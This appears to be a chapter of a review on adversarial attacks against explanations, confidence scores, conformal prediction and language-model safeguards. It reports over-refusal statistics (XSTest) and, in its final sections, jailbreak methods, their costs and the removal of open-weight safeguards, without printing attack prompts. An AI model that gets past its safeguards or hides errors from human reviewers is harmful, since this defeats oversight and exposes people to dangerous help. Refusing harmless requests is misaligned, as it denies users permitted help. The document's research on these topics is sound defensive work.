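Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ_max is the largest curvature in the area, and d is the length of the shortest path between the images along which the output stays constant. C depends on the network's weights, and β describes how sharply its units switch on. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so they have a kink at zero, where the curvature is infinite. A softplus unit, (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz)), rounds off the kink, and a smaller β makes it rounder. For a ReLU network β is effectively infinite, so the theorem sets no limit.

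Experiments show that large changes are possible, which an upper limit alone doesn't prove. Dombrowski and colleagues chose a target map for each image and searched for small changes to the image that would reproduce that map while keeping the network's output nearly constant. They attacked six explanation methods, using 100 images for each. Every image kept its label, and the full list of class probabilities hardly changed. They could make the map for a photograph of a dog match the map for a cat, or make a map display a sentence stating that it was fake.

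Their remedy is to compute the explanation with a copy of the network that uses softplus units and a β of about 1. The original network still makes the predictions, so accuracy is unaffected. For manipulated images, this produced maps close to the originals. It also worked fairly well against an adaptive attack. When the attacker targeted the smoothed explanations directly, the resulting maps were much less like the attacker's chosen map. Averaging the maps of 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image gave similar protection but took more computation.

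Smoothed maps are less faithful to the real network because they explain a copy of it, which resembles the original less as β gets smaller. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that, in the original maps, a gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity both before and after the attack, so the fragile part is the network. A lasting remedy might therefore be to train less sharply curved networks (whether adversarial training also improves explanations is a separate question). Both groups gave the attacker full access to the network, so their results don't show how well an attacker without that access would do.

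A model's developer may also mislead auditors. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a developer can build a model whose explanations hide its reliance on a protected attribute, so an auditor may need access to more than the explanations.

### Internal features of language models

Researchers often explain language models by examining their internal activity instead of scoring parts of the input. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates this activity into a short list of active "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers give each feature a label, such as "sports" or "legal language", based on the text that activates it.

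*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the list of features stays the same when a single token (a word or part of a word) in the input changes. The researchers used three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of short text, such as news headlines and film reviews. In the main results, changing one token left only 20% to 30% of the original features on the list. When the attacker instead tried to imitate the features of an unrelated text, the overlap with that text nearly doubled. Attacks aimed at one feature at a time could switch off about 90% of the features the researchers chose.

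Replacing a token can change a text's meaning, in which case the features should change too. Li and colleagues therefore ran a gentler test in which another language model replaced one word with a synonym. Between 66% and 73% of the features stayed on the list, and none of the individual features they were tracking switched on or off. This suggests that relying on one strongly active feature is safer than relying on the whole list, at least when nobody is attacking.

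To find out whether the fault lay in the model or in the sparse autoencoder used to interpret it, the researchers trained simple classifiers called probes. Each probe detected one broad concept per dataset, such as whether a review was positive, directly from the model's activity. After the attacks, the probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. This suggests that the model's representation of that concept survived and that the sparse autoencoder made the change look larger than it was. The evidence is limited, because a probe for positive sentiment would not detect changes in anything else.

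One likely cause is that many sparse autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, so a feature near the cut-off can vanish from the explanation after a modest change in strength. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives examples of features that drop out of this set when someone paraphrases the text. In a sentence about a singer's favourite colour, one feature fell from 128th to 205th place.

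Researchers have also recently studied whether the same features reappear when they retrain the autoencoder. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that reappeared were easier to interpret. The share with descriptions that perfectly predicted when they would activate was about 4.5 times as high as among the other features. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim and Dasari (2026) showed how to use a single training run to predict which features will reappear, mainly by checking how closely other features surround them. This would help researchers discard features that arose by chance in training, but a feature can reappear in every run and still be easy for an attacker to switch off.

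### Sending the least confident cases to a human

Developers often use confidence scores to choose which cases a person checks. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The developer automatically accepts its answers on the 900 cases with the highest scores and sends the other 100 to a reviewer, who corrects any mistakes.

| How the 100 deferred cases are chosen | Errors the reviewer catches | Errors left among 900 | Error rate |
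|---|---|---|---|
| By confidence, without an attack | 70 | 30 | 3.3% |
| At random | 10 | 90 | 10.0% |
| By confidence, when an attack hides every error | 0 | 100 | 11.1% |

The model gets 90% of the 1,000 cases right in every row. With the attack, the reviewer sees only correct answers, so the accepted cases have a higher error rate than if the developer had accepted everything. The reviewer may also think the model is better than it is.

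An attacker who controls only some of the cases does less damage. If the developer defers every case below a fixed confidence threshold, and the attacker pushes 20 of the 70 deferred errors over it, the 920 accepted cases include 50 errors, or 5.4%. Reviewers can detect such attacks by also checking accepted cases at random. In a sample of 45, they would expect 1.5 errors normally and 5 if the attack had hidden every error, so they would need several samples to be sure of an attack.

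### Attacking confidence without reducing accuracy

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that an attack can come very close to the worst row of that table. Their attack changes the image to lower the model's confidence when its prediction is right and raise it when the prediction is wrong. Whenever a change would alter the predicted label, the attack halves the change and tries again, so accuracy stays the same.

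One attack was tested on SelectiveNet, a type of network that learns to decline difficult inputs. Before the attack, one version accepted 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images and misclassified 0.67% of those. Changing each colour value by at most 0.005, on a scale of 0 to 1, raised the error rate among accepted images to 8.29%. The highest possible rate was 8.30%, since the network misclassified 6.46% of all images, so the attack caused it to accept nearly every image it got wrong.

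On ImageNet, they measured the error rate among accepted images, averaged over every possible confidence threshold. The table shows the results for EfficientNetB0, which always got 22.3% of all images wrong. If its confidence scores were random, the average would also be 22.3%, so higher figures mean the scores were worse than random. The last column is for an adversarially trained version with an overall error rate of 23.4%.

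| Largest change per colour value | Attacker uses other networks | Attacker knows the network | Adversarially trained, attacker knows the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| 0.0005 | 7.9% | 29.2% | 14.5% |
| 0.005 | 18.5% | 55.3% | 57.0% |
| 0.05 | 30.1% | not tested | not tested |

The results for the smallest changes are less alarming than they look. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one step, so it would disappear if the attacker had to save the image this way. A change of 0.005 is slightly more than one step, so it could survive.

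Adversarial training halved the damage from the smallest changes but didn't help against the larger ones. Averaging the confidence of several networks helped a little, mostly against small changes. The adversarially trained network came from a method that uses adversarial examples to improve ordinary image recognition, so training aimed at stronger attacks might have done better. But *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adversarial training doesn't explicitly require confidence to match accuracy on perturbed inputs. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest training against confidence attacks instead. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) does something similar for a model that outlines objects in images: during training, an attacker searches for perturbations that make the model confident but wrong, or unsure but right.

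The full attack requires knowing which of the model's predictions are wrong. This is hard for an outsider who alters thousands of other people's images, but easy for someone who submits a forged document and already knows the right answer for that case.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to express uncertainty with a guarantee. Instead of one label, the model gives a set of labels, and a larger set means more uncertainty. The method works with any classifier:

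1. Set aside some examples with known labels that the model didn't train on.
2. Give each example a score for how badly its true label fits the model's output, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to it.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α and find the score that separates the best-fitting 1 − α of the examples from the rest. With 999 examples and α = 10%, this is the 900th lowest score.
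4. For a new input, include every label that scores below this threshold.

The set C(x) then contains the true label y with a probability of at least 1 − α:

Pr(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

This property is called coverage. It holds even if the classifier is poor, though the sets must then be larger. The proof assumes the new input is exchangeable with the examples set aside, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. An input that an attacker has altered breaks this assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports that changes too small to see can reduce coverage drastically.

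For example, suppose the threshold score is 0.8, so the set includes every label with a probability above 20%. A classifier given a photo of a dog assigns 55% to cat, 25% to dog, 15% to fox and 5% to rabbit. Its top answer is wrong, but the user can see from the set {cat, dog} that the animal might be a dog. An attacker who lowers "dog" to 16% and raises "cat" to 64% shrinks the set to {cat}. The top answer is still cat, but the user can no longer see any doubt about it.

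Robust conformal prediction accounts for such changes. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues with the first version. The defender proves a limit on how much an allowed perturbation can change a label's score, then includes every label that could have been within the threshold before the attack. If an attacker can change each probability by at most 10 percentage points, the defender includes every label above 10%. The set for the manipulated photograph becomes {cat, dog, fox}, which contains the right answer.

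The unmanipulated photograph gets the same three labels, although the ordinary method would have given it two. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) explains that robust sets are larger because the robust set for an altered input has to contain the whole ordinary set for the original. The paper's method needs just one copy of each input with random noise added. It guarantees coverage only on average over that noise, and an attacker could break the guarantee if the noise were fixed.

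Some attackers may try to enlarge the prediction sets. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that adds as many labels to the set as possible. A set with all the labels is certain to contain the right one, but it gives the user no information. Defenders who report only coverage would miss this attack, so they also need to monitor set size.

It is unclear whether adversarial training helps. Cresswell cites an experiment in which it made models less certain and their prediction sets larger, even for unaltered inputs. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports smaller sets after adversarial training. It also studies a different defence, attacking the examples used to set the threshold, and gives conditions under which coverage then stays close to its target.

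### The stated confidence of language models

Users can ask a language model to state its confidence in an answer as a number, such as "80%". In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower these numbers by making small changes to questions. Their main tests used two older models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with three sets of questions and four ways of asking for confidence.

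In one attack, Obadinma and Zhu replaced words with synonyms, swapped neighbouring words or removed words. Stated confidence fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, and 42% of the answers that had been right changed. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, by contrast, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Confidence should fall when answers get worse, but here it often fell too little. When GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned step by step about medical questions, its average confidence fell only from 96.6% to 94.8%, although 24% of its correct answers had changed. Some wrong answers may have become right, which would offset part of the loss. Most of the defences that Obadinma and Zhu tested were ineffective or made matters worse.

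Stated confidence can also shift when nobody is attacking. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models the same partial solutions with and without additional context, and on average the models stated lower confidence without it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small group of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of them made stated confidence considerably more accurate. If stated confidence depends partly on such components, it is weak evidence of whether an answer is correct, even without an attack.

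One proposed remedy, *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026), adds distracting text to a prompt and lowers the model's confidence score if its answer or its uncertainty changes. Across six language models and seven sets of classification tasks, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 23% to 7%. The test did not include an adaptive attack, though. An attacker who knew about the method could look for an input on which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer whatever text surrounds it.

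Developers could also hide confidence scores from users. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests using them only internally, for example to decide which cases go to a human, because accurate scores might help attackers. Hiding the scores would block attacks like Obadinma and Zhu's, which check the stated confidence after each change, but not the version of Galil and El-Yaniv's attack that uses other networks, because that attacker needs only the predicted labels.

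## Are robust models easier to explain?

Adversarially trained image classifiers usually have saliency maps that make more sense to people. It is less clear whether the models themselves are easier to understand, and most of the evidence concerns images.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared networks with and without adversarial training on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. For each image, they mapped the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, only rescaling the map and clipping extreme values. The maps looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other details that a person would use to recognise the object.

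They also attacked both kinds of network with much larger changes than they had used in training. The attack on an ordinary network produced a noisy version of the original image, while the attack on a robust network often produced an image that looked like another class. They described their work on gradients as "only exploratory" and compared the maps by eye.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

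Tsipras and colleagues explain the difference with an invented task, in which the label is either +1 or −1. Each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the rest of the time.
- Many weak features each equal the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature alone predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time because the noise mostly cancels out. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

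An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06, which is twice η, can make all the weak features look as if they came from the opposite class. The average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is still 95% accurate.

No classifier can combine the two advantages. Let p be how often the strong feature is right, here 0.95. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

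robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%.

The strong feature and the weak features disagree in about 5% of unaltered inputs, where the weak ones are right, and in about 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong one is right. The classifier can't tell these two situations apart. If it makes errors on only 1% of unaltered inputs, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of disagreements, so it classifies at most 19% of attacked inputs correctly (a fifth of 95%).

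The two strategies also lead to different explanations. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights. The accurate classifier spreads its weight over 10,000 features that individually mean almost nothing, while the robust one puts its weight on a single feature.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real photographs contain fragile features that help a classifier but mean nothing to people. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a new class for it, such as "cat". They then changed the image very slightly until an ordinary network put it in the new class, and relabelled it to match. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the altered images, and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

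| Labels in training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the last row, every dog might be labelled "cat", so a network that learned what dogs look like would misclassify real dogs. The networks must have learned something from the tiny changes that also helps classify ordinary photographs.

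The middle row is slightly weaker evidence, because the changes may also have strengthened robust features of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh that found this effect could account for a small amount of accuracy. The effect can't explain the last row, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

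These results suggest that a noisy saliency map may be accurate. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on fragile features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Methods that remove noise from an ordinary network's map may hide some of the features the network uses, whereas adversarial training changes the network itself.

They also proved, for two bell-shaped clouds of points, that robust training can turn the gradient toward the line between the clouds' centres. Suppose the centres are at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and the variance is 1 in the first coordinate but only 0.05 in the second. The most accurate classifier gives the coordinates weights of 1 and 10, because the second varies so little within each cloud. Its gradient is 58 degrees from the line between the centres. An attacker can easily exploit the second coordinate, so robust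 training reduces its relative weight. If the weights became equal, the angle would fall to 18 degrees.

Fragile features are probably not the whole explanation of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are, arguing that if they are as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes research in which the features did poorly when models learned without labels or reused what they had learned on a new task.

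### Does robustness always cost accuracy?

If ordinary networks get some of their accuracy from fragile features, removing those features should lower that accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' robust network was about 8 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than the ordinary one. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet models, also reports a trade-off. A curve fitted to the results implies that raising accuracy from 60% to 80% reduces the change needed to fool a model by about two-thirds.

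But the trade-off depends on the data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on digits when there were few training examples, probably because the perturbed images acted as extra data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only robust training produces it. Ordinary training produces a classifier that is accurate but fragile.

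### When a clear map means a distant boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how closely a saliency map resembles its image. If x is the image and g is the gradient of the score for the predicted class, their measure is

alignment = |x · g| / ‖g‖

Here x · g is the sum of each pixel times its gradient, and ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, alignment equals the distance from x to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change to x that can alter the label.

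For example, suppose a classifier computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and predicts "yes" when the result is positive. The gradient is (3, 4), with length 5. The point (2, 1) scores 10, so its alignment is 10/5 = 2. The shortest path to the boundary runs directly opposite the gradient. Moving 2 units that way leads to (0.8, −0.6), which scores 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the distance to the boundary is also 2.

A classifier that computes 4x₁ − 3x₂ also puts this point in the "yes" class, but with a score of only 5. Its alignment and distance are both 1. Its gradient is 63 degrees from the direction of the input, compared with 27 degrees for the first classifier. The classifier whose gradient looks more like the input is also harder to fool.

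This equality no longer holds if the classifier has a constant term. If the first classifier computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the distance falls to 1, but the gradient and the alignment don't change. Deep networks have many such constants. They are also made up of many linear pieces, so the gradient at an image may change before the boundary. With more than two classes, the distance depends on the gap between the top class and the nearest competing class, but the saliency map usually shows only the top class's gradient.

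Etmann and colleagues trained networks with different levels of robustness by penalising large gradients. On ImageNet, the more robust networks had higher median alignment, so clearer maps are not unique to adversarial training. On digits, alignment rose with robustness at first and then levelled off. Within a single ImageNet network, however, an image's alignment did not correlate with its distance from the decision boundary. A clear map for one photograph is therefore little evidence that its prediction is hard to change.

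### Clear maps and faithful maps

A saliency map can look sensible without showing how a model works. An edge detector would draw an outline of a dog without using the classifier. Gradients do depend on the classifier, but they show only how its output responds to very small changes in the image, so a clear outline doesn't show whether the classifier would still recognise the dog without its ears.

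Resemblance to the image is also an imperfect measure of a good explanation. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels are zero, so they add nothing to x · g. Yet a missing stroke may be what distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Etmann and colleagues therefore warn against treating alignment and interpretability as the same thing.

The benefit may not extend beyond images. Tsipras and colleagues attribute it to training against changes that people ignore, such as slightly different pixel values. It is less obvious which small changes to a loan application a person would ignore. Cresswell argues that in other kinds of data, robust features don't match what people perceive, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

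The evidence cited for this is limited. Two of Cresswell's three sources, by Jia and Liang and by Carlini and Wagner, present attacks on reading-comprehension and speech-to-text systems, respectively. The attacks show that these systems are fragile, but they don't show how robust training affects their explanations. The third, by Zhou and colleagues (2025), concerns explainability in engineering applications of adversarially trained convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

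### Packing many features into few dimensions

Recent research explores superposition as a possible cause of adversarial weakness. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with the "stop sign" feature by 0.05, activating each by 0.1 raises "stop sign" by 0.5.

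Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks that packed in more features were generally easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability when features lay in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also made networks pack in fewer features, so packing and robustness each affected the other.

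For ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness reduces superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. Using equally few features, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the internal activity of more robust networks more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee understandable features. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* that a specific feature can absorb a more general one even when reconstruction is good.

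Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps to predict what attacks would look like. In small networks that compressed 6 classes into 2 dimensions, the changes PGD found closely matched the predicted ones (a similarity of 0.97 out of 1). When a network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the training data forced the networks into similar arrangements, but only 5% of the time when it didn't.

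The link was weaker in larger image classifiers. When CIFAR-10's ten classes were compressed into two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, even though the researchers used successful attacks, so something other than overlap must have contributed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial weakness but isn't necessary for it.

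### A robust language model

If robust training reduces packing, it might also make language models easier to explain. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi continued training copies of it on the same billion tokens, some normally and some adversarially. The attacks changed the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, not the words.

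The main test was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" with the right name. The ordinary model and the most robust one were both right more than 99% of the time. As measured with the sparse autoencoders, the robust model used 1,196 features at the relevant points in the sentences, 26% fewer than the ordinary model's 1,612.

Elimadi then looked for each model's circuit, a set of internal connections that can reproduce the behaviour on its own. The table shows how many of the 32,491 connections were needed, according to a search that tried only certain circuit sizes.

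| Share of the behaviour reproduced | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model was no simpler when the account of its behaviour only had to be rough, but its circuit was an eighth of the size when the account had to be nearly complete. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared with different training text and in the other robust models that passed Elimadi's checks.

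A circuit of 2,000 connections is still hard for a person to follow, and counting connections doesn't measure whether anyone understands them. On a second task, completing a date range with a later year, the robust model also used fewer features, but it performed worse, so it may have used fewer because it was doing less. Elimadi also cites Bereska and colleagues (2025), who show that adversarial training can increase the number of features a model represents. Elimadi's results are encouraging for one skill in a small model, but they are weak evidence about today's much larger models.

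## Does safe behaviour hold up under attack?

Language models that refuse harmful requests in ordinary use often comply under attack, although experts now need hours instead of minutes to break the best-protected ones. How well refusals hold up depends mostly on how much effort the developer has put into defending the model and whether the attacker can alter it.

### When a failed attack proves little

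Developers train language models to be "aligned", which here means helping with most requests but refusing harmful ones. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* tested in 2023 whether such training still works when a user searches for the input most likely to defeat it. The researchers used two leading automated attacks to add as many as 30 tokens to a conversation, and counted how often three small models then produced a chosen toxic phrase. The stronger attack's highest success rates were 84% on GPT-2, which had no safety training, 61% on a LLaMA model trained only to chat, and 8% on Vicuna, whose training discouraged toxic answers.

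The attacks' poor results on Vicuna don't show that safety training made it robust, because the attacks usually fail even when a solution exists. The researchers tested this by using brute force to find short strings that made GPT-2 produce an unlikely word, then checking whether the attacks could also find a solution. The stronger attack succeeded in 11% of these cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens.

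Attacks through images succeeded every time on all three image-reading systems in the study. Images are easier to attack than text because an attacker can follow the gradient by changing pixels gradually, which isn't possible with words. The researchers conjectured that better text attacks would also work, and Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) confirmed this about a month later in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

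### The same requests, with and without an attack

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The benchmark compares a model's ordinary safety with its safety under attack. It starts from 1,200 prompts that could draw harmful answers. Testers send each prompt to a model unchanged, then in several versions altered with publicly known jailbreaks. Another language model judges whether each answer is acceptable. The table gives averages for 39 text models with downloadable weights.

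| Subject of the prompt | Acceptable answers, no attack | Acceptable answers, under attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9% | 56.4% | 23.5 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9% | 58.7% | 15.3 |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 |
| All 12 subjects | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 |

All 39 models scored worse under attack. On a five-grade scale, 29 fell by one grade and six by two. Five models that also accept images dropped from 83.3% to 58.0%, though the testers tried only two kinds of attack on them.

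The size of the drop is less certain than the table suggests, because the judge makes many mistakes. On a hand-labelled set of answers, it passed 17.1% of the unacceptable ones and failed 29.7% of the acceptable ones. At those error rates, it would pass only about 70% of answers even if all of them were acceptable. It passed 80% of the answers to ordinary prompts, so it must have wrongly failed a smaller share of acceptable answers there. If the measured rates apply to answers given under attack, a 60% pass rate means that about 81% of the answers were acceptable, and the judge's errors account for some of the 20-point drop. Goel and colleagues regard the judge as too inaccurate for a finished benchmark but consistent enough to compare models, since the grades are relative to a reference model.

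Other features of the design make the benchmark too easy. The attacks are public and the same for every model, so a developer could have trained against them. The score is an average over all the attacks, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure risk, because an attacker needs only one success. The results are also anonymous and leave out commercial models such as ChatGPT. MLCommons still listed the benchmark as a draft in mid-2026.

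### How much work a jailbreak takes

When nearly every model eventually fails, the effort an attacker needs is more informative than whether the attack succeeds. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures that effort by having its own experts try to break commercial systems. They look for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they had found one for every system tested, and the answers obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

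The effort needed to break safeguards varied widely. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one using a publicly known weakness, and over 7 hours to break the later one with a newly invented attack. But most of the improvement was in a few areas. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the effort at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

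*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, estimates how much it costs to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The testers could jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and $24 was enough in Grok's weakest area. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, though a cheaper attack could still exist because that figure only reflects how far they searched. Every weakness they found was of a known type for which another developer already had a defence.

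Hours and dollars measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak the first time. If someone publishes it, everyone else can use it without that effort until the provider fixes the weakness, so the speed of the fix matters as much as the initial effort. A successful jailbreak may also do little harm. AISI warns that its measure of compliance doesn't capture whether a novice could use the answer.

The type of attack also affects how models rank. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked the two models with 7,826 harmful requests. Both resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked any more, and most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026),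 added a third model and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. This should reduce the kind of judging error that affects AILuminate.

Longer conversations can reveal weaknesses that a single message doesn't. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message and multi-message attacks on 15 commercial models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single message and 24.7% over several. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.1% and 73.4%. But for Amazon's Nova Lite, the rate was almost 35 percentage points lower over several messages. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits from alarming results, but the differences in both directions are a good reason to run both tests.

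### Models whose safeguards anyone can remove

An attacker who can download a model's weights (its parameters) doesn't need a clever prompt to get past its safeguards. AISI found that basic techniques remove the trained refusals of such "open-weight" models with few resources, and that users can switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can't repair a copy already on someone else's computer. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (August 2026) reported that researchers there and at FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the safeguards in all of them.

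Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model failed if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its original form and about 3 after someone had removed its safeguards, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026).

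The overall failure rate is harder to interpret because every model with its safeguards removed failed, so the rate depends on how many of those the testers included. Some prompts also opened with a plain statement that the user was a terrorist, so a model that answered them had failed an ordinary safety test rather than given in to an attack. Tech Against Terrorism had asked 27 leading models simple one-off questions in July, and its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* reported that about a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help.

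Removing a refusal also can't add knowledge that the model lacks. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article by the organisation's director, Adam Hadley, about the July results, distinguishes capability, which limits how much help a model could give, from safeguards, which determine how much it does give. Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 97 to 3 shows how fragile safeguards are, but the model is small and dates from 2024, and a stronger model with the same weakness would be more dangerous.

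The only sign the October report found of terrorists using the models it tested was one extremist chatbot. It also found more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that advertised uncensored or unprotected versions. Hugging Face replied that it removes content that violates its policies. It also said that some of the report's recommendations, which include restrictions on distributing modified models, could harm open research. Meta pointed to its own safety evaluations and its ban on harmful uses.

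### What the defences cost

Refusal training is the basic defence. The developer shows the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This barely raises the cost of running the model, but it can make the model refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 such requests for *XSTest*, including questions about how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2, one of the most cautious models of the time, refused 38% of them outright.

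Many developers add classifiers, separate models that check the user's input, the main model's output, or both, and block anything that looks harmful. Anthropic trains its version on synthetic examples of allowed and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. That version refused too many harmless requests, but a revised one raised refusals of real users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. When Anthropic opened the revised version to public attack in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

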